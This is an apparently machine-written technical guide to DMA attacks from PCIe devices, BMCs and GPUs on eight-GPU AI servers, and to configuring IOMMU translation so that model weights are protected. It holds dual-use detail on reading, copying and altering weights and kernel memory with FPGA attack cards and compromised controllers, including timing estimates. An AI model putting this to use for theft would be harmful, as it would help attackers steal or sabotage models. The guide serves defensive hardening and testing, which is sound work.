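# DMA attacks from PCIe devices and IOMMU protection in GPU servers

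## How PCIe devices reach memory and what an IOMMU checks

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write a computer's memory without the processor (CPU) copying the data. Disk drives, network cards and graphics processors (GPUs) all use DMA, because a CPU that had to move every byte would have little time for anything else. But a device with unrestricted DMA can read any secret in memory and overwrite the operating system without alerting software on the CPU.

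An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware between devices and memory that limits which addresses each device may use. Intel's version is VT-d, AMD's is AMD-Vi, and Arm's is the System MMU (SMMU). *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) describes the three as broadly similar. According to the paper, DMA attacks first spread in the early 2000s with Firewire, a cable standard that gave external devices access to memory. Engineers had originally designed the IOMMU for assigning devices to virtual machines. In 2012, macOS 10.8.2 became the first operating system to turn it on by default as a defence against malicious devices.

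In a server that runs AI models, the most valuable data in memory is often the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An attacker can copy the weights to run the model elsewhere, or alter them to change what it does.

### The devices in an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300 is a current machine of this kind. NVIDIA lists two Intel Xeon CPUs with 2 TB of ordinary (host) memory and eight GPUs with 288 GB of their own memory each, about 2.3 TB in all. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards link the GPUs to other servers at 800 gigabits a second each. They use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a card in one server reads or writes memory in another without either server's CPUs handling the data. Two BlueField-3 DPUs (data processing units, which are network cards with their own processor cores and operating system) serve the storage and management networks. The server also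 has ten solid-state drives and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server, view its screen and attach disks remotely. The BMC keeps running when the server has too little power to boot. Each BlueField card has its own BMC, and NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* shows these on the separate management network too. The server therefore has about thirty devices besides the CPUs, each with its own firmware, the built-in software that runs it.

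PCI Express (PCIe) connects nearly all the devices in a GPU server. *IOTLB-SC* (Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman, 2023) describes it as a network of point-to-point links, though it is often called a bus. Each device connects to a switch or directly to a root port. The root ports belong to the root complex, the part of the CPU where PCIe links end and where the IOMMU usually sits. Large servers have several IOMMUs. Tiemann and colleagues used Xeon machines with four per CPU, one for each root port. NVIDIA's reference design for B300 servers spreads the devices evenly across CPU sockets and root ports.

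Server layouts differ. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao et al., 2025) describes an Alibaba server model with four RDMA cards, four PCIe switches and eight GPUs. In the DGX B300, the ConnectX cards connect directly to the GPUs. In both machines, a network card can reach a GPU without going through the CPU. The GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own interconnect, and that traffic doesn't pass through the CPU's IOMMU.

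A PCIe device can receive requests as well as send them. Each device has one or more base address registers (BARs), which define the physical addresses that the CPU and other devices use to reach its registers and memory. In a simplified address map from Lu and colleagues, written in hexadecimal, a GPU has addresses 0x00 to 0x0F, a network card has 0x10 to 0x1F, and main memory has 0x20 to 0xFF. A write to 0x05 goes to the GPU whether it comes from the CPU or the network card. When one device reads or writes another this way, it is called peer-to-peer DMA. GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's method for letting a network card access GPU memory directly, depends on it.

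### One read without an IOMMU

Suppose a server has to send 512 bytes of weights from host memory to another server. The network card sits at PCI address 17:00.0, which is where NVIDIA's documentation places one of the eight ConnectX cards in a DGX B300. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the Linux kernel's manual for driver writers, distinguish three addresses for a buffer like this one. The program uses a virtual address, X. The memory chips answer to a physical address, Y. The device uses a third address, Z, and on a simple system without an IOMMU, Z is the same as Y. The transfer then goes like this:

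1. The driver passes X to the kernel's DMA mapping function, along with the length and the direction of travel, and gets back Z. Here Z is just the physical address, say 0x1A2B3CD5C8.
2. The driver writes a descriptor, a short record containing Z and the length, into a ring of such records in host memory.
3. The driver writes to one of the card's registers, through the card's BAR, to signal that there is work.
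4. The card fetches the descriptor, which is already a small DMA read. It then sends a PCIe memory read request for the data, containing the address, the length and the card's requester ID.
5. Switches forward the request to the root complex, which passes it to the memory controller. The data travel back to the card in a completion packet.
6. The card sends an interrupt to announce that it has finished, and the driver releases the buffer.

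The requester ID is a 16-bit number with eight bits for the bus, five for the device and three for the function. One device can contain several functions, each of which acts as a separate device. The requester ID for 17:00.0 is 0x1700. The two ports of one BlueField card in the same server, cc:00.0 and cc:00.1, have the IDs 0xCC00 and 0xCC01.

Nothing in the fifth step checks the card's request against the driver's descriptor. The descriptor specifies where the card should read, but a card with altered firmware can request any address and receive the contents. RDMA cards do have their own permission table. Lu and colleagues describe how the driver fills it with the memory regions that an application has registered, and the card checks it on each transfer. The table limits requests from remote computers, but it doesn't protect against the card's own firmware, because that firmware enforces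 it.

### The same read with an IOMMU

With translation on, the kernel's mapping function in the first step picks a free I/O virtual address (IOVA) for the buffer, adds an entry to the IOMMU's tables that links this IOVA to the physical page, and returns the IOVA as Z, for example 0x80806045C8. The card's request now arrives at the root complex with this IOVA, which the IOMMU must translate to a physical address before the request can reach memory.

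In the basic mode described in Intel's VT-d specification (revision 5.20, April 2026), the IOMMU starts with the requester ID. The bus number selects one of 256 entries in a root table, here entry 0x17, which points to a context table for that bus. The device and function numbers select one of 256 entries in the context table, here entry 0. That entry gives the device's domain, which is the isolated environment software has assigned it to, and the location of the domain's page tables. AMD uses a single device table instead of these two levels. A 2009 AMD patent application by Kegel and Hummel describes logic that selects the table entry by the requesting device's identifier. A newer Intel mode can also use a process number in the request, so that one device can serve several programs under separate page tables.

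The page tables form a tree. Each table has 512 entries of eight bytes, so nine bits of the IOVA are enough to choose an entry. The IOMMU cuts the address into four such pieces and a remainder of twelve bits. With made-up table addresses, the walk for 0x80806045C8 runs as follows:

| Bits of the IOVA | Value | IOMMU reads the entry at | The entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 to 39 | 1 | 0x9000008 | next table, at 0x9001000 |
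| 38 to 30 | 2 | 0x9001010 | next table, at 0x9002000 |
| 29 to 21 | 3 | 0x9002018 | next table, at 0x9003000 |
| 20 to 12 | 4 | 0x9003020 | page, at 0x1A2B3CD000 |
| 11 to 0 | 0x5C8 | no lookup | offset within the page |

Adding the offset to the page gives 0x1A2B3CD5C8, the same physical address as before. The entries also contain read and write permissions. Because the driver declared that this data travels from memory to the device, the kernel can allow the card to read the page but not write to it.

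If the card requests the next page up, at IOVA 0x8080605000, the walk reaches an empty entry and the IOMMU blocks the request. A write to the permitted page also fails, because the card lacks write permission. In both cases the IOMMU records a fault that the operating system can log, giving defenders evidence they wouldn't get from an unprotected server. The device normally can't resume a blocked transfer the way a program resumes after a CPU page fault, so a mistake in the tables tends to look like a broken device.

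The IOMMU checks access by whole pages, the smallest of which is 4 KB. Our 512-byte buffer shares its page with 3,584 other bytes, and the card can read all of them. Intel's format also allows pages of 2 MB and 1 GB, which shorten the page-table walk but expose more memory. Markettos and colleagues call this kind of leak a spatial vulnerability. They also describe temporal vulnerabilities, in which a mapping remains after it is no longer needed and the memory behind it has been reused.

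Caching causes some of the temporal gaps in protection. Four memory reads per request would be slow, so the IOMMU keeps recent translations in the IOTLB (I/O translation lookaside buffer). After the driver unmaps a buffer, the old translation can remain there until software removes it. Operating systems differ in whether they do this immediately (strict mode) or later in batches (lazy mode). The IOTLB also leaks a little information because all devices behind one IOMMU share it. Tiemann and colleagues used a programmable card to time its own memory accesses, inferred from the delays which translations were cached, and recorded traces of a GPU-accelerated database. This attack reveals access patterns but not memory contents, and it requires a hostile device behind the same IOMMU as the victim, so it is a minor worry for someone guarding weights.

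This protection assumes that the operating system has given the device restrictive translation tables. In passthrough mode, the host's own devices use physical addresses and can reach all host memory, even though the IOMMU is on. A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS) also allows some devices to mark requests as already translated.

### Which devices an IOMMU can tell apart

An IOMMU can apply separate rules to two devices only if their requests reach it and carry different requester IDs. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* notes that older PCI devices behind a bridge all appear under the bridge's ID, so they must share one set of rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes cases where requests never reach the IOMMU. The functions of one card may have an internal path between them, and a switch without Access Control Services (ACS) may send a request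 directly to a neighbouring device.

Linux therefore sorts devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of one or more devices that the IOMMU can isolate from all others. When Linux hands devices to virtual machines or ordinary programs, it allows only one owner per group. Anyone inspecting a server should also assess isolation by group, because if a GPU and a storage controller share one, a flaw in either exposes the other, even if the page tables are set up carefully.

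### Where the weights are

A model starts as a file on a local drive or on remote storage behind a DPU. When a program reads the file, the drive or network card writes the data into the page cache, the part of host memory where the operating system keeps recently used file contents. The program commonly copies the weights from there into a pinned buffer, which is host memory that the operating system does not move, so its physical address stays valid for DMA. The GPU then reads the pinned buffer into its own memory. The cached pages can remain long after loading has finished, because the operating system reclaims them only when it needs the space. A server with 2 TB of host memory may therefore hold a complete, unused second copy of a large model.

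| Copy of the weights | Who can reach it with no IOMMU | Who can reach it with translation on |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache | every device that can do DMA | the drive or network card that fills it, while the mapping lasts |
| Pinned host buffer | every device that can do DMA | the GPU, and any network card for which a driver has mapped the buffer |
| GPU memory behind a BAR | the GPU itself, and every device with a PCIe route to the window | the GPU itself, devices with a mapping to the window, and neighbours whose requests bypass the IOMMU |

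The right-hand column holds for a server whose operating system maps one buffer at a time. When a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) assigns a physical device to a guest, it can't determine in advance which parts of the guest's memory the driver inside will use. Lu and colleagues found that in their cloud this meant pinning effectively all the memory of a container (theirs run inside small virtual machines), which took 390 seconds for 1.6 TB. They built a system that pins memory on demand, largely to avoid this delay. When the whole guest is mapped, the IOMMU keeps the device out of other customers' memory, but the device can still read everything in its own guest, including model weights. A customer who rents such a machine and trusts the IOMMU to protect a model from the attached network card is probably mistaken.

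### Three attackers

An attacker with physical access to a server can insert a malicious card. The card can identify itself as any product, because a device reports its own identity to the operating system. Markettos and colleagues used this to choose which driver to attack. If the IOMMU is off, the card can in principle read and change all physical memory. If translation is on, the card starts with no mappings and gets them only when a driver accepts it and starts to use it. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack, in which a card made rapid requests to a few memory locations until bits flipped in adjacent rows of the memory chip, an effect known as Rowhammer. An IOMMU might not stop such an attack, because it checks addresses and every address used could be a permitted one. The paper presents escape from IOMMU isolation as possible in principle,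 and its initial tests ran with virtualisation disabled.

A device that belongs in the server can also become malicious if somebody replaces its firmware, whether in the factory, in transit or through a bad update. Markettos and colleagues include this case for network cards. It is harder to handle than the inserted card because the operating system keeps giving the device mappings for its normal work. A compromised ConnectX card that serves GPUDirect RDMA has legitimate access to GPU memory, so the IOMMU will approve its requests there. The card can also send stolen data out of the building over the network. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which the card could send in ten seconds at its rated 800 gigabits a second if nothing on the network blocked it. A compromised drive has no network connection of its own, so it would need another device or a person to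 get the data out. DPUs need particular care because they run a full operating system that attackers can break into over the network.

The remaining attacker needs no physical access to the server. An ordinary program with permission to use a GPU, but no administrator rights, takes control of the GPU and uses its access to memory. *GPUThor* (2026) assumes that the IOMMU is on and that the attacker can run programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The attacker either takes turns on the GPU with a victim or wants to become administrator on a single-tenant machine. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports a complete attack of this kind. It uses Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which gives the program access to all of the GPU's memory, and then gains administrator rights on the CPU despite the IOMMU. A similar attack, GeForge, works only with the IOMMU disabled, according to The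 Hacker News (2026). These results concern GPUs with GDDR6 memory, found in workstations and some cloud servers, so they don't carry over directly to the B300, which uses HBM. In these attacks, the program reaches weights in the GPU's memory before it sends any request across PCIe, so the IOMMU has nothing to check at that stage.

### Reading weights and altering them

Theft and tampering need different permissions. Stealing a model's weights requires read access to most of a very large file and a way to send the data out. Sabotaging the model, or planting a hidden behaviour in it, requires only write access to what may be a small part of the weights. The IOMMU can limit each device to the kind of access it needs, since the GPU only has to read the pinned buffer during loading and a drive only has to write to the page cache. Whether it does so depends on the drivers. Miller and colleagues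 strongly encourage driver writers to state the direction of each transfer exactly, but they also guarantee that a two-way mapping will work, and the long-lived mappings that drivers use for descriptor rings are always two-way.

In practice, write access is more dangerous than read access. A device that can write to the operating system's own memory can take control of the CPU, and software with that control can read the weights wherever they are. Tampering through DMA can also be hard to trace. If a device changes weights in the page cache, the operating system has no record of the change, so it does not write the page back to the drive. The file on the drive stays correct, and the altered copy is lost once the system reuses the page or restarts.

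## Testing an unprotected server with FPGA attack cards

A server's owner can test whether a malicious card could read the server's memory by installing a card that attempts to read it. The usual tool is PCILeech, free software that security researcher Ulf Frisk first presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2016. It runs on a second computer and controls the card in the server under test. Most of these cards use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure by loading a file.

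When the server starts, it detects the card as an ordinary PCIe device. The second computer then sends the card an address over a USB cable. The card puts the address into a PCIe read request, the same kind a network card sends to fetch a buffer, and the root complex returns the data at that address. The card passes the data to the second computer, which asks for the next address. Writing works the same way, except that the request carries the new data. The server needs no special driver, according to the tool's documentation (ufrisk, *PCILeech*).

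In the 2017 talk *Public FPGA based DMA Attacking*, Frisk credits the attack to earlier work over Firewire, academic FPGA research from 2010 to 2012, and Dmytro Oleksiuk's public FPGA design of 2017. PCILeech made the attack cheap and easy. Its first hardware used a USB chip limited to 32-bit addresses, which reach only 4 GB, or about 0.2% of the memory in a 2 TB server. To read the rest, the tester first had to insert code into the operating system. Firmware Security's *PCILeech FPGA released!* (2017) announced support for FPGA boards, which can address all memory directly. The first board cost $495, plus $66 for the USB part, and using it required no knowledge of FPGAs.

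In *Live memory attacks*, Frisk lists researchers, red teamers (people that organisations hire to attack them), governments and game cheaters as users of these cards. Forensic investigators want to copy a running computer's memory without installing anything on it. In *PCILeech and MemProcFS*, Frisk (2022) demonstrated a companion program that presents that memory as a set of files to click through. Testers use the cards to show a client that an attack works, as Pen Test Partners did on a Dell desktop with its case open. Cheaters read a game's memory from a second computer, out of reach of the anti-cheat software on the first. That software may look for known attack cards, so sellers have reason to make theirs resemble real products.

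### Why checking a card's identity doesn't stop it

A list of approved vendor and product numbers can't reliably keep out attack cards, because every device reports its own numbers and the owner of an FPGA card can choose any. Rothwell (2019), in *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals*, built the simplest imitation of an Intel network card that Linux would accept as working, and a list that approved the real card would have approved it too.

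Refusing to load a driver doesn't help on an unprotected server, because the card's requests reach memory without one. PCIe has a setting that forbids a device to start requests, but it is in the device's own registers, so a malicious card can ignore it. The port above the card has a similar setting that the card can't override, so turning off the ports of unused slots is worthwhile.

An inventory of devices will still reveal an extra card in a slot that should be empty, but not a card that has replaced a real one and copied its identifying numbers. Stronger checks would require the device to prove its identity cryptographically, which Rothwell lists among possible future defences.

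### How long it takes to copy a model

Copying a trillion-parameter model (1 TB) takes about 83 minutes at 200 MB/s, a typical speed for current cards. The table lists the times for other speeds that Frisk has published.

| Hardware | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| First FPGA board, 2017 | 75 MB/s | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Common FPGA cards | 190 to 220 MB/s | 76 to 88 minutes |
| GBOX | 400 MB/s | 42 minutes |
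| ZDMA, over Thunderbolt 3 | 1,000 MB/s | 17 minutes |
| HPE iLO 4 management controller with altered firmware | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |

These speeds are for the card and its cable. The server's memory and its own network cards are much faster, so an inserted card is a slow way to steal a large model, but an 83-minute copy would still fit easily within a night shift.

Installing the card may be harder than copying the weights. Someone has to enter the data centre, open the server and find a free slot. Doing this safely usually requires switching the server off, which erases the weights from memory, so the thief has to wait until the server loads the model again. Drive bays are an easier target, because modern solid-state drives are PCIe devices and many servers let staff swap them while the server is running. The second computer doesn't have to stay beside the rack. *PicoDMA* (Sandin, 2019)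 presented an attack card with a radio link, although a radio would probably be too slow to send a terabyte.

The thief also has to find the weights. A terabyte of weights fills about 244 million 4 KB pages, which the operating system may have scattered across physical memory in any order. The records that link each page to its file are in the same memory, so one solution is to copy all of it and reassemble the weights later. Copying 2 TB at 200 MB/s takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. Some physical addresses belong to devices or to nothing, and ufrisk warns that reading them may freeze the target, which would draw attention during a production run.

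The server's memory keeps changing while it is being read, which is a serious problem for forensic investigators, who need a consistent picture of one moment. *HyperLeech* (Palutke, Ruderich et al., 2020) solved this by using DMA to insert a hypervisor beneath the running system. The hypervisor can then take a snapshot all at once. *Leveraging Intel DCI for Memory Forensics* (Latzo, Schulze and Freiling, 2021) halted the CPU through its debugging interface during the read. The problem is less serious for a thief copying a model's weights, because they don't change while the model answers questions. If the system reclaims some cached pages during the read, a second pass over a fresh copy would fill the gaps.

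A card that can write to memory avoids most of these difficulties. PCILeech can insert code into the operating system's kernel and then fetch files from the server's drives. *IOMMU and DMA attacks* (Delaunay, 2019) describes changing the password check in a running computer's memory so that any password works. An attacker with that much control can open the model file by name and send it out over the server's own network. The 83 minutes therefore give a defender no safety margin, because changing a few bytes takes almost no time.

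### A management controller as the attack card

The attacker may not have to insert a card, because some servers already contain a device that can do the same job. The BMC in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, called iLO 4, connects directly to PCIe. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, found a flaw in iLO 4's web server, CVE-2017-12542, that let anyone who could reach it over the network skip the login or run their own code on the BMC.

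They then looked for a way to reach the host from the controller. One of the controller's programs collects hardware error reports that the host leaves in its memory. It reads them through a 16 MB window, which maps a section of the host's physical memory into the controller's own address space. The researchers found that they could move this window anywhere in host memory and both read and write through it. They used it to place code in the running Linux kernel, which let them run commands on the host as administrator. They didn't test the attack against an active IOMMU.

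In Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, Périgaud then connected iLO 4 to PCILeech. The controller read memory at about 1 MB/s, far too slow to read out a large model. But it found the Linux kernel and loaded code into it in only 2 minutes and 38 seconds, without being given the kernel's location. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used the same access to recover the NotPetya ransomware's encryption key from an infected server's memory. They then used the key to undo the encryption that kept the server from starting.

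HPE released a fix in May 2017 without announcing it, and published a security bulletin in August. In January 2018, Périgaud and colleagues scanned the public internet and found 3,788 iLO 4 controllers, about a third of them running a fixed version. They also showed that an attacker could permanently replace the controller's firmware, because the hardware didn't verify the first code it ran. Reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't remove the altered firmware. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reports that attackers have used a controller implant against Gen8 and Gen9 servers.

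The evidence for other controllers is mixed. Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, took full control of Dell's iDRAC 8 but found no way to read host memory from it, though one microcontroller close to the PCIe bus remained unexplained. For ASPEED, whose chips many server makers use, Moore's August 2026 talk *Lights Out* describes DMA to the host as possible but difficult and still in progress. Moore mistakenly lists Iooss's work as a successful read of host memory. *BMCLeech* (Latzo, Brost and Freiling, 2020) presents a forensic tool that runs on a controller with OpenBMC, an open-source firmware, and copies host memory, so the capability isn't confined to HPE.

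According to Moore, the IOMMU still applies to the ASPEED controllers, but a controller that can change the host's startup settings may be able to turn the IOMMU off before the operating system starts. A controller can also reach the host without DMA. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in a widely used controller firmware. NVIDIA's testers got from the controller to the host by using the controller's remote screen and keyboard to change how the server started. NVIDIA's own DGX H100 relies on a baseboard management controller, so the owner of an AI server needs to keep the management network separate and the controller's firmware up to date, whether or not the IOMMU is on.

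### What an authorised test proves

The tester runs an ordinary program on the server that puts a long random string in memory, then searches for the string from the second computer. If the tester finds it, a card in that slot can read memory that no driver assigned to it, and the server is unprotected in its current configuration. The server should hold no customer data and do no important work during the test, since a bad read may freeze it.

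A failed scan is harder to interpret. According to its documentation, PCILeech doesn't work if the operating system uses the IOMMU, but a faulty cable or a disabled slot also makes the scan fail. The tester should therefore repeat the scan with the same card in the same slot and the IOMMU off. If the string appears only then, the IOMMU blocked the first scan. The operating system's log should also contain faults from the blocked scan with the card's requester ID.

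Even so, the tester has only shown that the IOMMU stops a card with no mappings. Markettos and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had declared attacks "foiled" after similar simple probing, in which the card never interacted with a driver. If a fake device works well enough for a driver to use it, it receives its own mappings and can attack through them. Rothwell began with a simple attack card but found it insufficient for complex attacks, so the Cambridge group went on to imitate a complete network card.

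The result also applies only to the slot and moment tested. IOMMU rules may differ between devices, so the IOMMU may confine the test card while the server's own network cards, GPUs and BMC can still reach all of memory. A scan of a running system does not test whether memory is protected in the minutes before the operating system starts, or against an ordinary program that takes over a GPU.

An IOMMU can also be active but protect only part of memory. When Markettos and colleagues tested Windows 10 with virtualisation-based security on, the IOMMU blocked a device from a few pages that held keys and other secrets, but the device could still reach the rest of memory, including the main operating system. A tester who probed only the blocked pages would have passed that machine, so a test report should list which memory ranges the card tried and which it could read or write.

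## Turning on translation and choosing the IOMMU mode

An attack card can sometimes read all of a server's memory even when the IOMMU is on, because Linux can run the IOMMU in a mode that leaves the server's own devices unrestricted. NVIDIA and AMD recommend that mode for most servers with their data-centre GPUs. An administrator who wants protection has to check four things in order: the switch in the server's firmware, the firmware tables that describe the IOMMUs, the kernel's default mode, and the mode of each IOMMU group.

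### The firmware switch and tables

Administrators turn on the IOMMU in the firmware menu, where the setting is usually called VT-d on Intel servers and IOMMU on AMD ones. If it is off, the operating system normally finds no IOMMU, whatever its own settings are. In its setup guide for the MI300X GPU, AMD tells administrators to turn it on, partly because Linux otherwise falls back to an older interrupt controller that can number only 255 logical CPU cores, so a larger server cannot use the rest. Large servers therefore tend to have the IOMMU on regardless of security concerns.

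NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, written for users of its GPU communication library NCCL, warns, however, that the IOMMU can reroute direct GPU traffic through the root complex, causing "a significant performance reduction or even a hang". One remedy it offers for physical servers is to turn off VT-d in the firmware. This prevents the rerouting but also removes the IOMMU's protection against every device in the server. The rerouting comes from the ACS settings of the PCIe switches, which an administrator can often change without turning off the IOMMU.

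With the switch on, the firmware passes the operating system a table describing the IOMMUs. Intel's table is called DMAR, AMD's IVRS and Arm's IORT. For each IOMMU, the table gives the address of its control registers and identifies the devices whose requests pass through it. An entry in Intel's table can name devices one by one or cover every device in a PCIe segment that no other entry names. The table can also reserve areas of memory that a device must always be able to reach. The operating system relies on this table, so a manufacturer's mistake in it can leave a device unrestricted even if the administrator has chosen every setting correctly.

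### Off, passthrough and translated

The simplest way to compare the modes is to ask which pages of host memory a network card can read.

| Mode | A card that the host itself uses | A card assigned to a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Off | all host memory | no safe way to assign one |
| Passthrough | all host memory | the virtual machine's memory |
| Translated | pages mapped for its IOMMU group, and any regions the firmware reserves for it | the virtual machine's memory |

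For the host's own devices, passthrough mode protects memory no better than having no IOMMU. The kernel maps each I/O address to the same physical address, so no request for ordinary memory fails. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* explains that in this mode the hardware still remaps interrupts but not memory addresses. A server's IOMMU can therefore be correctly reported as "enabled" even when a compromised network card can read every page of memory.

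Translated mode greatly reduces how much memory a card can reach. Suppose a card has 64 receive queues, each with 1,024 buffers of one 4 KB page. The card can reach those 268 MB of buffers, its descriptor rings and the data it is sending at that moment. The receive buffers take up about 0.01% of the memory in a 2 TB server. The card can reach a larger share if a program registers a large buffer of weights for RDMA, because the driver then maps the whole buffer.

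Translated mode can be strict or lazy, but choosing between them matters less than turning translation on. A kernel help text in Garry (2021), in *[PATCH v15 0/6] iommu* describes even lazy mode as "considerably more secure than passthrough mode or no IOMMU".

### Setting the kernel's default

Whoever builds a Linux kernel chooses its default IOMMU mode. According to the kernel's help text, reproduced in the LKDDb database entry *CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH* (2025), passthrough gives trusted devices "unrestricted access to memory with minimal performance overhead", and anyone unsure should leave it off. SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 nevertheless uses passthrough by default. Huang's Lenovo guide, *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel*, lists the defaults of Linux distributions, but boot parameters override them, so an administrator should check the running server.

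On Intel and AMD processors, `iommu=pt` selects passthrough and `iommu=nopt` selects translation. The equivalents `iommu.passthrough=1` and `iommu.passthrough=0` also work on Arm. Linux's official parameter list included `iommu=pt` without explaining it until a patch added a description (Dunlap (2026), in *[PATCH] iommu*). Many administrators have probably copied `iommu=pt` from tuning guides without knowing that it turns off memory protection for the host's devices.

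Some kernels leave Intel's IOMMU unused unless the administrator adds `intel_iommu=on`. AMD's *Kernel Parameters* lists that parameter as necessary for AMD GPUs in Intel servers, but not in AMD servers. An Intel server with only `iommu=pt` may therefore have no DMA remapping, in which case it can't safely assign devices to virtual machines. To get translation, the administrator should set `iommu.passthrough=0` on Intel, AMD and Arm servers, and also `intel_iommu=on` on Intel servers.

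After a restart, the boot log contains a line that begins "iommu: Default domain type" and ends with "Translated" or "Passthrough". Linux prints this line even on a machine without a working IOMMU, so "Translated" alone does not confirm that translation is on. The administrator should also confirm that IOMMU groups exist and that the network cards, GPUs and drives belong to them.

### Different modes for different groups

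Since version 5.11, Linux has let an administrator see and change the mode of each IOMMU group, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs kernel iommu groups* page. The mode can be `DMA` (strict translation), `DMA-FQ` (lazy translation) or `identity` (passthrough). The page describes passthrough as "Maximum performance but zero protection". To switch a group between translation and passthrough, the administrator must first detach its devices from their drivers, so this is best done before the server starts work.

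Translating by default and making exceptions is safer than the reverse, because a newly inserted card gets the default. Even one exception is risky, because the kernel and the IOMMU's page tables are both in host memory. A compromised device in passthrough mode can rewrite them and remove the restrictions on every other device. Confining the drives and management devices but leaving the eight ConnectX cards in passthrough therefore protects the host from a compromised drive but not from a compromised network card.

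### What vendors advise for GPU servers

NVIDIA's *DGX Software Stack* includes a package that sets `iommu=pt` on every Intel or AMD DGX server it lists, from the A100 to the B300. The documentation says the setting "enables optimizations for the CPU inside the DGX A100", and elsewhere ties it to AMD's Rome processors. Neither reason explains its use on the B300, which has Intel processors. The same package adds `intel_iommu=on` only on servers with Intel's Emerald Rapids processors. On other Intel models, the kernel's default determines whether the IOMMU is in use, but either way the network cards can read all host memory.

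The owner of a DGX B300 who wants translation therefore has to override NVIDIA's configuration. A later package update could restore the old setting, so the owner should check the boot log after every update. To save time, NVIDIA's software also configures the kernel not to clear newly allocated memory. A page that a driver has just mapped may then still contain old data, which the card can read if the mapping is two-way.

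NVIDIA's advice used to be worse for security. In a 2021 guide to GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly between drives and GPUs, NVIDIA wrote that `iommu=off` "works the best in terms of functionality and performance". Passthrough mode at least lets a host assign devices to virtual machines safely, which it can't do with the IOMMU off.

AMD lists `iommu=pt` as a required parameter for its Instinct data-centre GPUs, mainly because bypassing translation improves performance, but also for compatibility with other vendors' drivers. But for Radeon GPUs that need peer-to-peer DMA, AMD recommends translated mode, so peer-to-peer traffic and translation can work together on at least some hardware.

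Intel (2026), in the Linux tuning guide for its 800-series Ethernet cards, also recommends passthrough because it "eliminates DMA overhead on host traffic" while virtual machines keep the benefits of VT-d. Arm's *IOMMU-based tuning* recommends setting `iommu.passthrough=1` and disabling strict invalidation. These vendors cite speed and compatibility, and none of them weighs the gain against the harm a compromised device could do. How much translation slows the server depends on the workload, so the owner should measure the slowdown before accepting the vendor's setting.

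Servers with NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processor are the exception. NVIDIA's *Appendix D* recommends `iommu.passthrough=0` because CUDA programs on Grace Hopper need ATS, which Linux on Arm doesn't enable in passthrough mode. SUSE's passthrough default stopped CUDA programs from running. Red Hat had the same problem with OpenShift, its container platform, and removed `iommu.passthrough=1` from the default Arm settings after the setting made NVIDIA's GPU check fail. NVIDIA's DGX software doesn't set passthrough on the GB200 or GB300, and *Platform Configuration*, NVIDIA's list of performance settings for Grace, doesn't change the IOMMU settings.

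A network card in a GB300 server may therefore have more restricted access to host memory than the same card in a B300 server, although NVIDIA chose the setting to make CUDA work. This benefit may not last, because NVIDIA describes the setting as a workaround until the problem is fixed. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* also lists kernel changes from 2024 that let a device use translation for individual programs while its other requests bypass it.

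### Trusted and untrusted devices

Linux classifies PCIe devices as trusted or untrusted based on where they are connected. If the firmware marks a port as external-facing, as it does for Thunderbolt ports on laptops, Linux treats every device behind that port as untrusted. It translates their requests even when the default is passthrough, doesn't let them use ATS, and copies data through a bounce buffer when a transfer would otherwise expose the rest of a page.

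Linux treats all other devices as trusted, including an attack card in an ordinary server slot. With `iommu=pt`, such a card can reach all memory as soon as the kernel detects it. Hot-swap drive bays are a particular concern because the firmware may describe them as internal. An administrator can find such mistakes by checking the group type of each device in a physically accessible slot or bay. If the type is `identity`, a device plugged in there can reach all memory. Translating by default solves most of the problem without firmware changes.

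Windows makes a similar distinction. Its Kernel DMA Protection, introduced in Windows 10 in 2018, mainly guards against devices plugged into external PCIe ports such as Thunderbolt. If a device's driver supports DMA remapping, Windows confines the device to the memory the driver assigns. If not, Windows by default blocks the device until an authorised user has signed in and unlocked the screen. The System Information program shows whether the feature is on, but even when it is, Windows may not confine the cards inside the machine. That depends largely on each driver's settings.

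### Gaps that remain in translated mode

Sometimes no IOMMU covers a device, either because the firmware table omits the device or because its requests don't pass through an IOMMU. The device's driver then uses physical addresses, as on a server without an IOMMU. On Linux, each device that an IOMMU covers has an `iommu_group` link in its `/sys` entry. If a device that can do DMA has no such link, the administrator should ask the manufacturer for a firmware fix or remove the device.

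Regions that the firmware reserves for a device, which Intel calls reserved memory regions (RMRRs), stay mapped in translated mode. Manufacturers use them, for example, to let a device exchange data with the management controller. The operating system shouldn't store its own data there, so a correct region is unlikely to contain weights. The danger is a region that is oversized or misplaced, or one that two devices share and could use to pass data to each other. Linux lists each group's regions in `reserved_regions`. On Intel servers, it also logs a warning at boot if a region overlaps memory that the firmware has offered for general use. The Linux kernel documentation distinguishes `direct` regions from `direct-relaxable` ones, which the kernel considers safe to drop when it assigns the device to a virtual machine. Linux won't assign a device that has a `direct` region.

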